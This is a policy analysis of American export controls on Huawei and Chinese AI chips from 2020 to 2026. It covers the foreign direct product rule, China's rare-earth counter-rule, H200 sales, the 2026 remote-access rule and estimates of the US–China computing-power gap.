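The discovery also casts doubt on the Ascend 910B as evidence of Chinese adaptation. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats it as such evidence, describing the processor as one that SMIC made for Huawei with older machines. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, the former official Chris McGuire says that TSMC made many of them. If so, part of Huawei's apparent progress in making chips at home came from a failure of enforcement. McGuire adds that the more of these chips TSMC made, the less SMIC must have been able to produce itself.

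### The gap with Nvidia

McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and helped assess Chinese chip production, so he is not a neutral judge of the controls. But he gives figures that others can check. He says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip and had TSMC make it. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024. Its best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two 910B processors and was slightly less powerful than Nvidia's three-year-old H100. By then, Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful. According to its own plans, Huawei would not produce anything better than the 910C until the end of 2027.

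Estimates of its output vary widely. The Commerce Department put production for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips, while others thought Huawei could make millions. Bloomberg reported that it planned to make 600,000 of its Ascend chips in 2026, double the previous year's number, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Nvidia expected to make about 5 million chips that year. If each Nvidia chip did the work of four from Huawei, the ratio of total computing power would be:

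(5,000,000 × 4) ÷ 300,000 ≈ 67

This figure is rough because it treats every chip as its maker's best and ignores differences in memory. If Huawei really made a million chips in 2025, the ratio would fall to 20. Nvidia also sells worldwide, whereas Huawei mainly supplies China. The gap is still large under all of these assumptions except the most generous to Huawei.

### Did the campaign succeed?

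Fishman's extract ends with a favourable verdict. Retaliation was "surprisingly limited", and Pottinger concluded that officials had "psyched ourselves out" about the danger of confronting China. The limited retaliation is evidence that the campaign did the United States little harm, but it doesn't show that the campaign achieved its aim. The evidence also covers only the first Trump administration. Jamie Martin, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in April 2026, points out that China later won concessions by restricting its own exports of rare earths.

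Fishman says the administration wanted to "downsize China's role in the world economy" and expected the effort to be permanent. It did not expect to change China's behaviour, whereas Obama had hoped to change Iran's. The policy should therefore be judged by how large Huawei and its industry are after several years. The revenue Huawei lost in 2021 counts in the policy's favour, but every year of recovery counts against it. That recovery matters a great deal given this aim, though it might not matter much under a policy meant to change behaviour if Beijing had conceded something first.

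Martin accepts that the strategy "appeared to bear fruit" in Britain, but says Huawei then recovered "in spectacular fashion", investing billions in AI chips and smart cars. *Hard Then, Harder Now* goes further, calling the company "arguably stronger" because it now has its own operating system and relies more on Chinese innovation. This is good evidence that Huawei has become harder to cut off, but weaker evidence that it is stronger overall, because its revenue had only returned to the 2019 level and its AI chips, once ahead on paper, had fallen well behind Nvidia's.

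McGuire measures success by the size of that technological lead. The best evidence would be a comparison with the chips Huawei would have today if TSMC still made them, which nobody can observe, but Huawei's position in 2019 suggests that the loss was considerable. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that a lead may not bring much security. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in technology for decades and remained a dangerous military rival, so chips that are merely good enough could serve China's purposes too. McGuire answers that China cannot make enough of them, because demand for AI computing is growing faster than Chinese factories can expand.

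If the goal was only to keep Huawei out of close allies' 5G networks, then its phones and AI chips are irrelevant. The rule's success depends on which governments excluded the company and whether they would have done so without the rule. Britain is strong evidence that the rule made a difference, because its security agency judged the risk manageable in January, then changed its advice in July and explained in writing that the rule was the reason.

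## Later controls built on the Huawei rule

Between 2022 and 2026, American officials wrote new versions of the foreign direct product rule for Russia, AI chips and chipmaking machines. China wrote its own version in 2025. According to Zerden, the experience with ZTE and Huawei informed the Biden administration's controls on Russia and on advanced chips. The October 2025 New York Times article *China's Rare Earth Restrictions Aim to Beat U.S. at Its Own Game* describes the Huawei rule as the basis of a series of global technology rules under Biden. This is accurate as legal history, since the later American rules keep the same conditions about product, American input and destination. But officials changed the target each time, and they also changed how they treated allies.

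### Russia

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS issued two new versions of the rule. One covered controlled types of goods, from electronics to aircraft parts, that foreign companies made with American technology, software or equipment and sent to Russia. The other covered almost any product made that way if the customer was a listed Russian military user. BIS had never before applied the rule to so much of one country's trade.

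The Russia rule exempted countries that imposed similar controls, at first the members of the European Union and five other allies. A German exporter therefore answered to the German government rather than the American one. South Korea was not on the first list and obtained an exemption in early March, after promising similar controls. Washington had bypassed Taiwan's government in the Huawei case and put its choice directly to TSMC, but with Russia the threat of American jurisdiction gave governments a reason to impose controls themselves. This arrangement is closer to an alliance than to secondary sanctions.

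The method suited Russia less well than Huawei because Huawei needed chips that only a couple of foundries could make, whereas Russian weapons makers could use ordinary chips that distributors sell by the million. Traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere kept supplying these chips. It was hard to hold foreign sellers responsible if they did not know the final destination, and the same weakness later helped TSMC-made chips reach Huawei.

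### AI chips and the machines that make them

On October 7, 2022, BIS extended the rule to China as a whole. One version covered advanced computing chips, another covered anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and a third covered 28 Chinese organizations, which BIS marked with a "footnote 4" on the Entity List as it had marked Huawei with a "footnote 1". Unlike the Huawei rule, the version for chips applied regardless of the customer, to any chip above set limits on calculating speed and on the speed at which chips exchange data.

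AI chips suited this approach. Nvidia, the leading designer, is American, but TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan with American tools, so the foreign direct product rule could cover many chips that a control on shipments from the United States would have missed. Regulators could also define AI chips by their performance, which is difficult to do for a phone part with many ordinary uses. And buyers had no easy way around the limit. Huawei could rebuild a base station with older, bulkier chips, but training a large AI model on older chips takes many more of them and much more electricity.

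Fishman's 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* helps explain the choice. Advanced AI chips met his test for a chokepoint better than 5G equipment did, except on the criterion of harm to the United States itself. China was a large market for Nvidia, so restricting sales would hurt an American company. Nvidia soon designed slower chips for China that fell just below the limits, and BIS tightened the limits in October 2023.

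The 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment had a gap much like the one in the Huawei listing, because they bound American companies and citizens while ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could keep selling. Washington persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls in 2023. In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to specified machines made abroad, with a stricter version for certain listed Chinese chip plants. A machine could now fall under American rules because it contained a chip made with American technology. This test excluded few machines, since nearly all modern machines contain chips.

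BIS nevertheless exempted more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose machines mattered most, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

| American rule | Target | Foreign-made goods covered | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Huawei and listed affiliates | Any item made with listed American technology, software or equipment | No exemption |
| February 2022 | Russia | Controlled types of goods; almost anything for listed military users | Exempt if they adopt similar controls |
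| October 2022 | China | Chips above a performance limit; almost anything for supercomputers or 28 listed organizations | No exemption |
| December 2024 | China's chip industry | Specified chipmaking machines | Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty others exempt |

### China writes its own version

On October 9, 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products made outside China. According to Trivium China's *China announces its own “foreign direct product rule” for REE-related exports* (2025), the requirement applied if a product contained more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, or if its maker had used Chinese technology to extract rare earths, refine them or make magnets from them. The law firm Jones Day (2025) identified Chinese counterparts to America's de minimis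 rule, foreign direct product rule and new rule on affiliates.

For a product that sells for $1,000, the American de minimis rule normally requires $250 of controlled content before it covers a sale to China, while the Chinese rule would have required only $1. The Huawei rule targeted one company, whereas China asserted control over sales between third countries regardless of the buyer. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the ministry would by default refuse licences to military users and to organizations on its own lists, along with their majority-owned affiliates. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China's New Rare-Earth Controls Send Shockwaves Through Global Supply Chains*, exports for advanced chip equipment and for AI with potential military uses would need case-by-case approval.

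Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in an article carried by MarketBeat that a South Korean phone maker would have to ask Beijing before selling phones to Australia. That may overstate Beijing's rule. Mayer Brown describes the 0.1 percent test as applying to foreign-made products listed in an annex, so much would have depended on whether officials treated a finished phone as one of them. The August 2020 rule had already put foreign phone suppliers in much the same position towards Washington. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society, quoted in The Durango Herald, thought Beijing was "copying Washington’s playbook" after seeing how well American controls worked against it.

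The newsletter Geopolitechs traces the measure to Article 49 of China's regulations on dual-use exports, which had already taken effect in December 2024. It also notes that, on the same day as the measure, China blacklisted TechInsights, the firm that had found the TSMC chip inside Huawei's AI processor.

The immediate dispute, though, was over the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on September 30, 2025 to extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed companies. China announced its October measures nine days later. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and controls on critical software. After he met Xi in South Korea, China suspended the October measures and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, each for a year. In November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new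 rare earth controls until January* (2026) and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). It is reasonable to treat the suspensions as a trade, because their dates match and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the American extension to the truce.

China therefore won the suspension of a significant American control with a rule that it never enforced abroad. The rule's provisions on foreign-made goods were not due to start until December 1, 2025, after the truce, so nobody found out whether companies in South Korea or Germany would have obeyed them, or how Beijing would have caught those that did not. The American rule, by contrast, was tested in 2020, when TSMC complied with it.

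Beijing's leverage may come more from its ordinary export controls. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed licences for seven other rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, and the requirement remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, so it can stop most shipments at its own border. Its position meets Fishman's conditions, a dominant share and the lack of a quick substitute, better than the American position in chips did. Beijing also needs no authority over foreigners to use it.

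In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that everyone becomes less secure when everyone tries to use chokepoints. The autumn of 2025 fits that description. Each side's threat led to another, and companies in third countries faced the prospect of needing permission from both governments.

### Selling China the H200

While the truce held, Washington relaxed its controls. In the summer of 2025 Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened chip, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December he allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" for 25 percent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. BIS wrote the change into its rules in January 2026 and reviews licence applications case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*.

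The decision reversed the aim of the 2022 rules, with which Biden's officials had tried to hold China at a fixed level of technology. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the Trump policy, beginning with the H20, as a sliding scale meant to keep China dependent on American technology. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, defended the H200 sales, arguing that China would get good American chips but not the best ones, and already had plenty of data centres.

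The permitted imports could still have been large. CNAS (2026), another think tank, estimated that the January rule could give China computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, reportedly planned to produce 600,000 AI chips in 2026. Even if each matched an H200, which is a generous assumption, the permitted imports would have provided about 50 percent more computing power than Huawei's planned output.

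But China was reluctant to buy. According to an opinion article in The Washington Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in the spring of 2026 that Nvidia had not completed any H200 sales and that Chinese policy was an obstacle. China's reluctance is a problem for the argument that sales would keep it dependent, since Beijing can see that purpose too. It also weakens the claim that the approval was a great concession to China.

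Observers give different reasons for Trump's change of course. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes it to fear of disrupting trade, which would make it another gain for China from its rare-earth threat. CFR cites reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other technology figures had lobbied the White House.

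### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres in other countries. In November 2026, BIS blocked most of this remote access with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. The rule has been binding since November 19, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may amend it afterwards.

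An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each figure it processes. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

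1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A Chinese company could therefore rent a few hundred H200s without triggering the rule, but not the tens of thousands that a leading AI developer would want. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Like the 2020 Huawei rule, it depends on what the seller knows and sets no minimum share of American content. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Huawei rule governed where a chip went, but the new control also governs who uses it after it arrives. An owner who bought chips lawfully may later need a licence to take on a large Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's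 statements about past arrangements of this kind contestable.

BIS also tried to fix the weakness that the Sophgo case exposed. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the new rule gives designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This makes it harder for a foundry to rely on not knowing who the real customer is.

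The 2026 controls treat friendly countries much more harshly than the 2022 Russia rule, which offered governments an exemption for cooperating. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high, although companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls.

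The politics in Washington had also changed. The Treasury had resisted action against Huawei, but according to the press release announcing the new rule (BIS, 2026), it directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Rhodium Group's later study, *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, calls the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The rule came out days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so the rare-earth threat had not given Beijing a veto over new chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open.

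### Chinese lithography and the case against controls

Chinese chipmakers may soon receive a domestic version of the immersion lithography machines that ASML sells, though the Chinese machines are not yet ready for production. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that American and allied companies are speeding the Chinese machines' progress by continuing to service equipment in China, and that existing American rules allow a response.

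A foreign direct product rule is of limited use here because BIS cannot expect a Chinese manufacturer to seek its permission before delivering a machine to a Chinese factory. It can only put pressure on foreign suppliers of parts, service or know-how, and many of those are in Japan and the Netherlands, which BIS exempted in 2024. Washington would have to withdraw the exemption or persuade both allies to act. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, prefer persuasion.

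Critics think the approach has reached its limits. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for CSIS, accepts that export controls can delay China but denies that they can secure lasting American leadership. Wessner would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. The Asia Society emphasizes that American makers of chip equipment lose Chinese customers and the income that pays for research. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites the growing maturity of China's equipment industry as a sign that the controls have encouraged the development they were supposed to prevent.

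That last argument is hard to settle, because China wanted self-sufficiency before 2022 and would have pursued it anyway. Rhodium's estimates offer a better way to compare the policies. They give the ratio of American computing power to the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2030:

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China, including remote access through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
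| Strict controls, including an end to H200 licences | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns, which counts against the view that they are useless. But their benefit is far greater if Chinese production grows slowly, and Wessner questions how long that slow growth will last. If strict controls also push China to build faster, the American lead under those controls may be 5 to 1 instead of 17 to 1, which could be no better than the 5 to 1 lead without them.

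All of these figures rest on the assumption that Washington can enforce its rules. Rhodium cites reports that Commerce paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. After the reports appeared, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Rhodium expects both deals and enforcement to be inconsistent, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing.
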